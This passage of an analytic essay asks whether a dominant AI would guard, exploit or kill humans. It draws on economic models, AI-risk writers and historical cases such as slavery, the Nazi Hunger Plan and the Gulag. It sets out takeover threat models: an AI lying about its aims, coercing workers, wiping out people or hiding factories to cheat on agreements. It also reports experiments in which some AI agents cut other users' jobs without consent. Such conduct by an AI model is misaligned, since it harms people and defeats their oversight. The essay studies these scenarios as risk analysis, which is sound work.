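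In this model, oil endangers taxpayers because they might take it from the ruler. A dominator with complete and permanent control would not have this worry, because it could keep both the taxes and all the resources.

### Promises that the weak cannot make binding

In the first row of the table, the victims would give up their claim in exchange for their lives. The rulers would prefer this too, since they would keep all 100 of the resource income and still collect 25 in taxes. But nobody can hold the weaker group to its promise if it later becomes strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to killing even when both sides know of an agreement they would prefer.

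Suppose the rulers have an income of 100 a year, worth 2,000 at a discount rate of 5%, and there is a 2% chance each year that the other group will seize it. The rulers' expected loss is 40 a year, more than the 25 the group pays in taxes, so they are better off without the group.

Rulers can use guards instead of relying on trust. If spending 10 a year on guards cut the chance of a seizure from 2% to 0.2%, the expected loss would be 4 a year. Keeping the people alive would then leave the rulers 11 a year better off (25 − 10 − 4).

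The weaker group can also make its promise more believable by giving up its weapons or letting the rulers watch it. This makes the group safer to keep alive, but leaves it defenceless if the rulers change their minds.

### Whether an AI would guard people or remove them

Soares and Shulman disagree about the same problem with AI, where the danger is that people might build a second superintelligence. Soares argues in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that removing people sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them from building one, especially since they would try to defeat the monitoring, and he asks why an AI would "leave clever antagonists" behind it.

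The superintelligent police that Shulman proposes in reply could also run people's homes and control the local machinery. They would require no new inventions, because the AI would already be using the same kinds of minds and robots everywhere else.

Rough arithmetic supports him on energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a guard needed no more than that, five guards would use as much power as the body of the person they watched, and guarding everyone this way would take about 4% of the energy humanity uses now. If each guard used 10,000 watts, five guards per person would take about twenty times humanity's present energy use, which is still only about a trillionth of the Sun's output.

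It is harder to say how reliable the guards would be. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance that people would seriously inconvenience it below one in a billion. But at a one-in-a-billion chance of failure each year, the guards would almost certainly fail at some point in the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. The damage would depend on when they failed. In the first few years a rival might ruin the AI's plans, but once the AI had spread to millions of stars, a rival that started on Earth would be far behind.

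Soares is still right about the indifferent AI in his post, because it gains nothing by keeping people who produce nothing, however few resources it takes to guard them. Shulman's answer matters for an AI with some reason to keep people, such as slight concern for them or the hope of trading with others who care about them. He shows that the resources needed to guard people would probably not outweigh even a weak reason to keep them.

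### Killing people the AI still needs

An AI that killed everyone as soon as it could might destroy itself. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI systems depend on an electricity grid and on chips that last about five to seven years. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. Chip-making is spread around the world, and much of the knowledge it requires is in engineers' heads, where an AI could not simply read it.

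The AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be sure without trying. Practising openly would alert people, who would notice an AI building chip factories much more easily than one lying about its aims. It could instead force or persuade the necessary workers to continue until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks that would be difficult because the workers are spread across so many countries and companies.

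Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* adds that trying to exterminate humans would consume a great deal of an AI's resources. Millions of people would smash computers and cables, and others would retreat to islands and mountains to fight a guerrilla war. An AI would be more likely to last if it rewarded human supporters and made people dependent on it, so the article predicts that humans would be domesticated, as wolves were, rather than wiped out.

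These arguments are convincing for an AI that cannot yet maintain itself. In the accounting rule, the clearing value, L, is negative for such an AI, because removing people would destroy the industry it runs on. But L rises as robots learn to run the industry, and by the time they can, a revolt is also least dangerous to the AI. One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it overstated the difficulties because it didn't consider how an AI would try to solve them. The reader agreed that the AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

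### What happens when watching people becomes cheap

Guarding a population used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and nearly twice as many informers to watch 16 million people, or roughly one watcher for every sixty people. Someone also had to read most of what the watchers reported. Computers can now do much of this work.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined data on unrest in China with records of government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. Protests are more common in good weather, but the increase was smaller in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies with these contracts also developed more new products, some of them for private customers, so spending on control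 helped the industry grow. Later work by the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years when they faced unrest.

Governments can spend more on security even when surveillance gets cheaper. The political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. Security spending and arrests of activists went up, while spending on public goods went down. He argues that a government that can't tell who its opponents are has to keep everyone fairly content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest those few and spend less on everyone else. The total cost of keeping people quiet can therefore fall even as the police budget rises.

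Surveillance can also make people less productive. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch found that parts of East Germany with more Stasi informers had less trust and weaker economies long after the Stasi had gone. A dominator that needs people to cooperate with one another would have to weigh this loss in y against what it saved on guards.

In the first example of the accounting rule, guards use 1 a year (g = 1) and the population brings in a net 3, not far above the 2.5 that makes it worth keeping. If g is 2, the population brings in only 2 and the dominator clears it away. If g is 0.1, the population brings in 3.9 and is much safer. Guards who need fewer resources can also help people who produce nothing. The dominator spares these people only if it values them at more than 3.5 a year when g is 1, or 2.6 when g is 0.1. This threshold can't fall below 2.5, even if g is close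 to zero.

So better surveillance makes a population less likely to die but also less likely to become free. A ruler who fears revolt may keep taxes moderate, and an owner who can't watch his workers may have to pay them. A dominator with cheap and reliable guards has neither reason to hold back, and could exploit people harshly for as long as it liked.

### Guards that could turn on their master

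Guards strong enough to control a population may also be strong enough to overthrow the ruler. In AD 193, the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, killed Emperor Pertinax and sold his throne to the highest bidder.

The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that a superintelligence could have a similar problem. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would need a second AI, specialised in gaining power, to take over the world. Because the second AI might keep the resources for itself, the first would face the same control problem that people face with AI, and might decide not to build the second.

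Gans limits this conclusion to certain AI designs. An AI that could improve its own abilities without changing its goals would not need a specialist, and guards that were exact copies of it might share its goals. Copies are safer if the goal is to make paperclips, since it doesn't matter which copy makes them. If the AI seeks power for itself, each copy may seek to be in charge.

Shulman's plan would take tens of billions of superintelligent guards, and the dominator might worry more about their loyalty than about anything people could do. But if it already runs an economy full of equally capable machines, it must have a way to control them, and the guards would add little to the danger. If it can't control such machines, it might rather kill people than build an army to watch them forever. Killing everyone would also take capable agents, but for a much shorter time.

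## One dominator or several in competition

A sole ruler that leaves something for next year can expect to collect it, but if several powers can take from the same people, one that holds back may only leave more for the others. In Colin Clark's analysis of whaling, a sole owner of a whale stock would hunt it to extinction only if his money could grow faster elsewhere than the stock did. Many whalers sharing that stock can ruin it even if each would have looked after it as sole owner.

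### A fishery that nobody owns

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that overfishing happens because the sea's resources yield no rent, which is the income an owner could collect after paying all the costs of fishing. In an invented example, each boat on a lake costs 20 a year to run and lowers the stock of fish by 1% of its natural level. With n boats, each catches fish worth 100 − n a year.

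A sole owner runs 40 boats. Each catches 60 and costs 20 to run, so he makes 40 × (60 − 20) = 1,600. A 41st boat would earn 39 after costs, but it would reduce the catch of each of the other 40 by 1, a total loss of 40, so he doesn't add it. If anyone may fish, an outsider will add it, because he gets the 39 and other people bear the loss. Boats keep arriving until there are 80, when each catches just enough to cover its costs.

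A few rival fleets, each choosing how many boats to run, fall between these extremes:

| Who fishes | Boats | Fish left in the lake | Total catch | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 40 | 60% | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Three fleets | 60 | 40% | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Seven fleets | 70 | 30% | 2,100 | 700 |
| Anyone | 80 | 20% | 1,600 | 0 |

The fish survive here because fishing stops being profitable. Rivals who plan ahead can still wipe them out. In *When is it Optimal to Exhaust a Resource in a Finite Time?*, Farzin and Akao (2006) describe a result by the economist Gerhard Sorger about a fixed group of users. If all the others harvest as fast as they can, anything one user leaves will soon be gone, so he does best to join them, but if the others hold back in a suitable way, he may do best to hold back too.

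Careful harvesting and a rush to harvest can both be stable under the same conditions, and the theory cannot predict which will occur. Two identical communities might treat identical lakes differently, and a community that has been careful for years might suddenly start a rush. A rush is more likely to be stable if there are many users, if they can harvest quickly, or if they are impatient.

People who share ownership of a resource can still limit access to it. Bishop objects that economists have misunderstood common property, which has helped people manage natural resources since prehistory. A village that can keep outsiders away and punish members who take too much is more like the sole owner than the crowd of 80 boats.

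### Roving bandits at sea

*Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) applies Olson's term "roving bandits" to modern fishing, which can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. These bandits do more damage as harvesting and transport improve, according to the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries*.

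Johnson, Wilson and colleagues describe one example, Maine's sea urchins, in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*. Japan's urchin stock collapsed in the mid-1970s, and buyers for the Japanese market turned to ever more distant coasts. They reached Maine in 1987, when fishers there landed 1.4 million pounds. Landings peaked at about 42 million pounds in 1993, and by the next year nearly 3,000 divers and draggers were licensed to harvest urchins. By 2009, landings had fallen to 1.45 million pounds.

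Maine began regulating the urchin fishery in 1992 and gave fishers an advisory role in 1996, but it did not limit the total catch. Johnson and colleagues also think the rules covered areas that were too large. Urchins live on particular underwater ledges, and any licensed diver could harvest any ledge in his zone, so if one diver left some urchins to breed, another could take them. Maine's lobster fishery has done better. It is managed at several scales that roughly match how the lobsters live and how local fishers organise themselves.

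### Parasites that share a host

Parasites can't plan, but natural selection gives them something like the same problem. A strain that multiplies quickly may infect more hosts, but it also tends to kill the host it is living in. The biologists Roy Anderson and Robert May analysed this trade-off in 1982. In its simplest form, the number of new hosts that one infected host goes on to infect, when almost nobody else has the disease, is

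R₀ = β(α)/(μ + α + γ)

Here α is the parasite's virulence, the extra death rate it causes. β(α) is the rate at which an infected host infects others, and it may rise with α. μ is the death rate from other causes, and γ is the recovery rate. An infection lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) on average, so R₀ is β(α) multiplied by this duration.

To illustrate, let μ = 0.05 and γ = 0.20 per month, and let β = 2√α, so that spread rises with harm but less and less steeply.

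| Virulence, α | New infections per month | Average length of infection | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 3.4 months | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 months | 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.8 months | 1.6 |

The middle strain spreads best, even though it kills half its hosts. This result depends on how β rises with harm. The most harmless strain would do best if spread didn't rise with harm at all, and the deadliest would do best if doubling the harm always doubled the spread.

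With this β, the best α equals μ + γ. If hosts die sooner of other causes, selection favours a more harmful parasite, because killing a host then sacrifices less future transmission. Similarly, a ruler who expects a short reign has less to lose by plundering the population.

The formula assumes one strain per host. If two strains share a host, the slower growth of one keeps the host alive for both, while the faster one produces most of the new infections. In 2005 Jacobus de Roode and colleagues infected mice with mixtures of malaria strains and found that the more harmful strains tended to crowd out the milder ones. Some bacteria are exceptions. They grow by releasing substances that all the bacteria nearby can use, and a strain that uses these substances without making any can slow the whole infection down.

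Transmission from parent to offspring has the opposite effect, because the parasite reaches new hosts only if its current host breeds. Sharon Messenger and colleagues tested this in 1999 with a virus that infects bacteria. They let it pass only from dividing cells to their daughters for either one day or eight days at a time, before letting it infect new cells. The viruses with the eight-day wait evolved to harm their hosts less and make fewer copies of themselves. Olson thought hereditary succession made kings look further ahead for a similar reason.

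### Australia's rabbits

The best-known case is the myxoma virus, which Australian officials released in 1950 to kill wild rabbits. The original strain killed about 99.8% of laboratory rabbits. Over the next three decades, the virologist Frank Fenner and others collected samples of the virus from the wild and tested them on laboratory rabbits, which had no inherited resistance.

| Years | Samples that killed over 95% of rabbits | Samples that killed 70–95% | Samples that killed under 70% |
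|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–51 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1952–55 | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| 1967–69 | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| 1975–81 | 5% | 67% | 28% |

Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin. The deadliest strains killed rabbits within about two weeks, so insects had little time to bite them. The mildest produced less virus in the sores, and the rabbits recovered. Strains in between spread best, and most of these strains still killed at least 70% of laboratory rabbits.

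Meanwhile, the wild rabbits became more resistant. A strain that killed about 90% of rabbits with no history of the disease killed only about 25% of those from a population that had been through seven epidemics. The virus then became more dangerous again, so its earlier fall in lethality was not a step towards peaceful coexistence. Peter Kerr and colleagues reported in 2017 that most virus samples from the 1990s caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits, similar to septic shock.

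The trade-off theory fits the early decades well, but the wider evidence is incomplete. In 2019 Miguel Acevedo and colleagues combined 29 studies and found strong evidence that parasites that multiply faster do more harm and spread faster. They could not tell whether spread generally levels off as harm increases, which the theory requires. Some harm also doesn't benefit the parasite. For example, bacteria that cause meningitis can kill by entering the brain, but they don't spread to other people from there.

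### A month's delay in a race

Rival powers may be unable to avoid the damage they will do together, even though they can foresee it. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano fears conflict between AIs most, because a lead of a couple of days may give one of them a much larger share of the total. An AI at war with an equal might also seize resources from people to win.

Two equally large AIs whose industry doubles every week would lose about one part in 66 billion of what they could eventually reach if both slowed down for a month to keep the Earth livable. If only one slowed down, the other would end the month about 20 times as large as the first, with 95% of their combined industry. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people would readily accept the joint delay, but would be far from willing to delay alone.

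An AI loses less by waiting when growth is slower. If industry doubles once a year, an AI that waits a month still has 48.6% of the total. But even that loss of 1.4 percentage points is 14 million times the billionth it was willing to give up.

An early lead could decide the final shares too. Both AIs start from Earth, so if their ships are equally fast, the first to launch will reach every galaxy first. The other would get a share only if the two agreed to divide the galaxies or if it could take some by force.

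In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds that if even some powerful AIs want a fast industrial expansion, it will happen unless the AIs that don't want it reach an agreement with them or fight them. He also thinks that many rogue AIs make it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race would soon end with one dominator, although people could die first. Two competing AIs could also agree to slow down, since both would then get nearly everything they wanted. But each would have to be able to verify that the other was complying, and a hidden factory that doubled every week would soon make cheating worthwhile.

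Even without a race, a rival can turn a ruler that taxes into one that strips. In the first example of the accounting rule, the population was worth 60 alive and 50 cleared away. If there is a 1% chance each year that a rival will seize it, keeping the population is worth only

3 × 0.99/(0.05 + 0.01) = 49.5

so the ruler does better to clear the people away now.

### Subjects who can leave

Rivalry can also protect people, as in Thompson's model, where an AI takes less from people so that they won't move to another AI's territory. Something similar happened after Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685. The ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia offered French Protestants land and tax relief, and nearly 20,000 moved there. The economist Erik Hornung found that a century later, textile workshops were more productive in Prussian towns where more of these refugees had settled.

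Suppose a person produces 10 units a year and needs 6 to live, and machines could earn 3 from the land and energy she uses. A single dominator would take 4 and leave her just enough to survive. If she can move freely between rival rulers, they will compete by lowering her tax to 3, leaving her with 7. They won't go lower, because they would then earn more from the machines. But if machines could earn 5 from the same resources, every rival would turn her away, because none would accept a tax of less than 5 and she can't pay more than 4.

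Competition therefore lets people keep more of their surplus, but it can't create one. It also works only if people can take what makes them valuable to another country, as a weaver can with her skill. A farmer has to leave his field behind, so a ruler that wants the field will be glad if he goes, and two rulers that want it may each hurry to seize it before the other does.

The rivals must also be willing to compete. If they agree to send back anyone who leaves, their subjects are no better off than under one dominator. An agreement between rivals could therefore save people from a destructive race or take away their only means of escape.

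### AI agents that share a resource

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave when several of them share a resource. For *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five AI agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double each month, so the agents can together take 50 tons a month without reducing the stock. Each agent chooses its catch privately, and then they talk.

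The best of the fifteen models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs across three such scenarios, while many smaller models used it up in the first month. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined the group, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took too much helped most models last longer, by four months on average. Many of the failures may therefore have come from poor foresight rather than greed.

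Newer models still struggle when there isn't enough for everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a similar fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When fish were plentiful, groups lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs, or 75% if the agents could write and vote on binding laws. Once the lake could no longer feed all five agents, these figures fell to 0% and 2.5%. The agents often proposed laws to expel members but rarely passed them.

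Putting one agent in a stronger position didn't solve the problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compared groups of four equal agents with groups of three "peasants" and a "king" who chose last and could take everything that was left. GPT-5 preserved the shared pool in all five runs among equals but in none with a king, whereas GPT-4o preserved it in every run of both. Under the game's rules, if each peasant took a sustainable share, a king would gain 25 by taking everything in the first round but could gain 240 over the whole game by taking only an equal share each round. Kings that emptied the pool early therefore failed to maximise even their own gain, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an efficient king would do.

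Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used more realistic tasks and some of this year's most capable models. They compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In the main test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs.

| Who runs the jobs | Claude Opus 5, share of the best possible result | Claude Sonnet 5, share of the best possible result |
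|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't talk | 7% | 2% |

Teams also did worse than the single agent at merging code before a deadline, booking urgent patients into a full clinic, and arranging group meals and trips. When arranging meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

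Many of these agents did nothing at all in the computing test, so they didn't fail in the same way as Gordon's fishers. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents did act aggressively, stopping or cutting back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so aggression doesn't explain the teams' poor results.

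*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports another failure that doesn't come from greed. Nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources. They could complete eight jobs if at least six requests went to one resource and two to the other. When all nine prompts to a model called Sol contained the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to the same resource and completed six jobs. When the numbers differed within each group, nine groups completed all eight. Rivals that are copies of one another may therefore fail to coordinate because they all make the same choice.

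These experiments are better evidence that separate agents waste shared resources than that rival dominators would destroy a population. None of the agents ruled anyone, and the fish and computing budgets they shared, unlike a population, couldn't flee, resist or stop working. The single agent in Paliskara and colleagues' tests could also see all the users' requests, so part of its advantage came from better information rather than the absence of rivals.

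Simple changes closed much of the gap. In the computing test, teams of four or eight did better than the single agent once they had a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. But somebody outside the team appointed the leader and wrote the instructions, and rival dominators would have nobody above them to do that.

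## How slaveholders and occupying powers treated the people they held

Slaveholders, occupying armies and camp commanders ruled over people, unlike the AI agents in these experiments. Historians have worked out in some detail how many people they held, fed, worked and killed. This history can show how they responded when people became cheaper or more expensive to replace, feed and guard. It cannot establish what a dominant power with capable machines would do, because these rulers were far from efficient and needed human workers.

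### Enslaved people in Jamaica and the United States

Traders landed just over a million captive Africans in Jamaica between 1655 and 1807. According to Richard Dunn's *A Tale of Two Plantations*, Jamaican planters bought more than 800,000 of them, and traders shipped the rest to Spanish colonies. Only 355,000 enslaved people were alive on the island in 1807. Traders brought about 427,000 captives to North America in total, and by 1865 its Black population was more than ten times that number.

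Sheridan (1983) estimates that, without new arrivals, Jamaica's enslaved population would have shrunk by 3.6% a year between 1701 and 1725, a rate that halves a population in 19 years. The estimated rate was 3.5% over the next 25 years, 2.7% from then until 1775, and 2.0% after that. The first two rows below compound his yearly rates over a decade.

| Enslaved population | Change per decade, without new arrivals |
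|---|---|
| Jamaica, 1701–25 | −31% |
| Jamaica, 1776–1800 | −18% |
| Louisiana sugar parishes, 1850s | −13% |
| United States as a whole, before the Civil War | About +25% |

### "To buy or to breed"

Planters asked whether it was better "to buy or to breed", a phrase that Sheridan (1985) uses as a heading. The answer depended on the price of a captive, the cost of raising a child, and the interest rate.

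Suppose an enslaved child costs an owner 2 a year in food, clothing and the mother's lost work until age 14 (the numbers are invented). The total is 28 if the owner ignores interest, 42 if he could have earned 6% on the money, and 56 at 10%. An owner who can earn 6% elsewhere would therefore buy young adults if a trader sold them for 35, but would do better to let enslaved families raise children if the price were 60. In practice, children started work well before 14, which lowered the cost, but many died young, which raised the cost of each one who survived.

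Captives were cheap because the people who seized them had not paid to raise them. Khan (2022) cites the historian Philip Curtin's finding that raising a child to age 14 in Africa cost more than an adult captive. After comparing what people could produce on each side of the Atlantic, Khan also concludes that transport costs and deaths cancelled out any gain in world output from the slave trade. Planters could still profit because they bore only part of the cost.

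A low price for captives also encouraged planters to work people to death. Suppose that driving people harder raises a planter's yearly income per person from 10 to 12, but also raises the share he has to replace each year from 4% to 8%. If a captive costs 40, he makes 8.8 per person after replacements by driving them harder, compared with 8.4 at the gentler pace. If a captive costs 60, he makes 7.2 by driving them harder, compared with 7.6. At the higher price, even a planter who cares only about profit would choose the gentler pace.

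Many owners of Jamaican estates lived in Britain and relied on managers who earned a commission on the crop. Like Olson's rulers with short reigns, these managers had a reason to get as much as possible out of the enslaved people in the short term and leave the losses to someone else.

### When replacements became dearer

The price of captives rose in the later eighteenth century, and the yearly loss of life among enslaved people in Jamaica fell. Sheridan attributes the fall partly to better food, clothing, housing and medical care. He also notes that more of them were by then women or had been born on the island, so some of the improvement would have happened whatever the planters did.

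Planters also protected the people they owned by wearing out people enslaved by others. Radburn and Roberts describe how, as prices rose, many planters hired "jobbing gangs" from other owners to dig holes for sugar cane, which was among the most exhausting work on an estate.

After Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, planters in its colonies could no longer buy people from Africa, so births mattered much more to them. Some paid mothers and midwives when a baby survived, and Jamaican law excused women with six living children from hard labour. The share of enslaved women in the British Caribbean who had no children fell from about half in the mid-eighteenth century to about a third by the end of slavery. In the United States, it was about a tenth.

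Jamaica's enslaved population still continued to shrink, to just over 300,000 by the time slavery ended in 1838. Barbados was the exception among the British sugar islands, and its enslaved population grew. By 1807 nine-tenths of the people enslaved there had been born in the Caribbean, and ten years later there were only 84 men for every 100 women. Planters elsewhere had spent decades buying mostly young men, and higher prices for enslaved people could not quickly undo the effects.

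### Why so many people died on sugar estates

Curtin emphasised disease. Perhaps a third of new arrivals died within about a year from infections to which they had no resistance. Traders also brought about two men for every woman, which kept births low. The sociologist Orlando Patterson put more blame on Jamaican owners, who he thought discouraged births because pregnancy and child-rearing took women away from work. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman pointed instead to the African custom of breastfeeding for two years or more, which delays the next pregnancy, and to a better diet in the United States.

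The historian Michael Tadman argues that sugar itself explains why some enslaved populations shrank, and he tests this against the sugar parishes of Louisiana. Deaths outnumbered births there even though planters bought people from Virginia and other American states, so neither the shock of a new continent nor African customs can explain the losses. Malaria can't explain them either, because it was just as common in nearby cotton parishes, where women had many children. During the sugar harvest people worked about 18 hours a day for some 70 days, because cut cane spoils quickly. Planters wanted strong men for this work and bought two men for every woman.

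Tadman also doubts that owners generally opposed births. A one-year-old child sold for 5 to 10% of the price of an adult man, and owners would not have paid that for babies they regarded as a burden.

Louisiana is good evidence against explanations based only on disease or African custom. Tadman's claim that sugar and slavery caused lasting decline only where planters could buy more people fits Jamaica less well. Deaths there outnumbered births for decades after Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. Some of this may be a lasting effect of the years when planters could replace people cheaply, because the people they had bought as adults were ageing.

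The enslaved population in the United States grew because women had so many babies, even though about 46% of enslaved children died before they were 15, compared with 28% of white children in the South. Its growth is therefore not evidence that owners treated people well. Each child added to an owner's wealth, and owners in the older states sold many young people to cotton and sugar planters further south, separating them from their families.

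Slavery therefore supports the view that a master's treatment of people depends on what they cost to replace. But planters who wanted fewer deaths still needed workers, because no machine could cut their cane. A dominant power that could cheaply replace workers with machines would not need people.

### Hunger in the occupied Soviet Union

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, German officials planned to starve millions of people there. Germany had depended on imported food, and the British blockade had cut off much of it. Herbert Backe, a senior official in the food ministry, proposed feeding the German army entirely from Soviet land and sending extra grain to Germany. Under what historians call the Hunger Plan, German forces would stop grain from moving from the southern regions, which produced a surplus, to the forests and cities of the north, including Moscow and Leningrad,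 which relied on it. Official guidelines of 23 May 1941 stated that tens of millions of people in the north would become superfluous and would have to die or go to Siberia.

The war had made Soviet grain more valuable to Germany, and Backe planned to take it from the people who ate it. No other modern plan comes as close to stripping a population because of resource pressure.

The German army never had enough soldiers to seal off whole regions, and many people survived by bartering for food in the villages. Hunger killed the most people where the Germans could surround them. The siege of Leningrad killed perhaps a million civilians, most of whom starved. Prisoners of war could not leave to look for food. Many camps were just fields behind barbed wire, where men slept in holes they had dug with their hands and ate grass and bark. On 13 November 1941 Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster-general,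 told other officers that prisoners who did not work would have to starve. The historian Christian Streit estimates that 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured died, about two million of them by February 1942.

### A shortage of workers

By the autumn of 1941 the quick victory Hitler expected had not come, and German industry was short of workers. On 31 October he agreed to use Soviet prisoners on a large scale in Germany, but hunger and typhus had left few of them fit to work. Only about 5% of the men captured in 1941 were working there by March 1942.

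Hitler then put Fritz Sauckel, a Nazi regional leader, in charge of finding labour. Soldiers and police rounded up civilians in Soviet towns and villages, including at markets and in cinemas, and sent them west by train. By August 1944 about 7.6 million foreigners were working in Germany, roughly a quarter of the workforce. About 2.8 million of them were Soviet citizens.

Germany starved about two million young Soviet prisoners to death and, within months, was hunting for workers in the Soviet Union. Feeding the prisoners through one winter would have taken grain that Germany wanted, but it would have kept open the option of using their labor later, which their deaths permanently ended. This is the same choice as in the earlier example of a dominator that is unsure what people will be worth next year. Backe and the army had planned for a war of a few months, so they gave almost no weight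 to what the prisoners could produce after that.

The turn to forced labour fits the accounting rule, since the regime kept more Soviet people alive when their work became more valuable. But the planners also despised the people they meant to starve, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the Hunger Plan an indifferent power would have carried out.

### Jewish workers whom the Germans murdered anyway

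The need for labour did not save most Jewish workers. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked whether he should have all Jews killed even if the army needed some as skilled workers. The ministry in Berlin answered in December that economic considerations should basically play no part.

In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the army commander in occupied Poland, warned that war production would suffer if the SS took away its Jewish workers. He counted 300,000 Jews, about 100,000 of them skilled, among just over a million industrial workers. He asked for time to train replacements and lost his post soon afterwards. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, allowed some workers to live for a while in camps under SS control, but wrote that they too would disappear one day. On 3 and 4 November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000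 Jewish prisoners in camps in the Lublin region. Many of them had been making uniforms and other goods for the German war effort.

Work postponed the deaths of some Jews under Nazi rule. The Łódź ghetto supplied the German army with clothing, and around 70,000 people were still living there in the summer of 1944. The Germans then sent most of them to Auschwitz. That same year, with labour extremely scarce, the regime brought tens of thousands of Jews from Hungary to Germany to build underground factories. It had murdered most of the others deported from Hungary as soon as they reached Auschwitz.

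Herbert (1993), in *Labour and extermination*, argues that the Nazi regime put ideology before economic interest. It exploited Jewish workers as long as this did not interfere with killing them, so their usefulness could only delay their deaths. It also treated Soviet workers brutally, but it did not aim to kill them all, and labour shortages gradually led it to feed them more.

Götz Aly and Susanne Heim read the evidence differently in a 1991 book on the economists, demographers and other experts who advised the German occupiers. Many of these experts believed that Poland and the Soviet Union had too many people for their economies, and that Jewish small traders and craftsmen hindered modern industry. Aly and Heim conclude that murder appealed to such planners as a way to reduce the population and reorganise the economy. On this reading, resource pressure helps explain the Holocaust as well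 as the Hunger Plan.

Herbert took up the same question in *Racism and rational calculation* (1994), which treats "utilitarian" arguments as a way of justifying policies within the Nazi world view. An official who already thought of Jews as enemies could tell himself that he was saving food or housing. This explanation fits the evidence better. In 1944 the Germans transported nearly 2,000 Jews from Rhodes to Auschwitz, which no plan to relieve crowding in Poland required. The journey took several weeks by boat and train, at a time when the army badly needed both.

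Economic pressure may still have affected the timing. The historian Christian Gerlach found that food shortages in 1942 helped speed up the killing of Jews in occupied Poland. The Nazis had already decided, for ideological reasons, that Jews would be the people who went without food.

In the accounting rule, the regime's hatred of Jews made v so negative that no amount of work by Jewish workers could make the regime want them alive permanently. The rulers in Esteban and colleagues' model kill only when it raises their income, so they would have kept these workers alive. The Holocaust is therefore weak evidence about what an indifferent power would do, but strong evidence that people cannot rely on their usefulness to protect them from a hostile one.

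### Bread and work in the Gulag

The Soviet Union also killed people whose work it could have used. The Gulag, its system of labour camps, held about 2.5 million prisoners at its height in the early 1950s. In *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, a study of the security ministries that ran the camps, Khlevnyuk argues that political terror took priority over economics. Between August 1937 and November 1938 the state executed almost 700,000 people. Many were healthy men, including specialists of the kind the camps constantly lacked.

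Soviet camp managers tried to get more work out of prisoners by tying food to output. Prisoners who exceeded their quota got more food, and those who fell short got less. Borodkin and Ertz explain in *Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG* why this often backfired. Suppose a man needs 3,000 calories a day to meet his quota. He falls ill and manages only 80% of it, so the camp cuts him to 2,400 calories. On that diet he can do only 65%, and the camp cuts his food again. The threat of smaller rations made strong prisoners work harder, but the cuts turned weak ones into invalids. At Norilsk, a mining and metal works in the Arctic, managers took 400 grams of bread out of the basic ration and offered it as a bonus.

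*Life in the Gulag* compares camp commanders with slaveholders in the American South. Slaveholders had more reason to keep the people they held healthy, because they lost part of their own wealth when an enslaved person died. A camp commander had paid nothing for his prisoners, and the courts might send him more.

The ministry itself counted 1,005,000 prisoner deaths in camps and colonies from 1941 to 1945, an average of more than one prisoner in ten each year. Its count excludes dying prisoners whom the camps released.

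### Releasing people to die

From 1930, official orders repeatedly allowed the Gulag's camps to release prisoners who were too old or ill to work. Officials called these prisoners "unfit for work ballast", as Ellman (2002) reports in *Soviet Repression Statistics*. Releasing them saved food and guards and improved the camps' figures for productivity and deaths. A wartime list of conditions that justified release included two medical names for starvation. In 1943 the head of the Gulag forbade camps to count prisoners who died after release.

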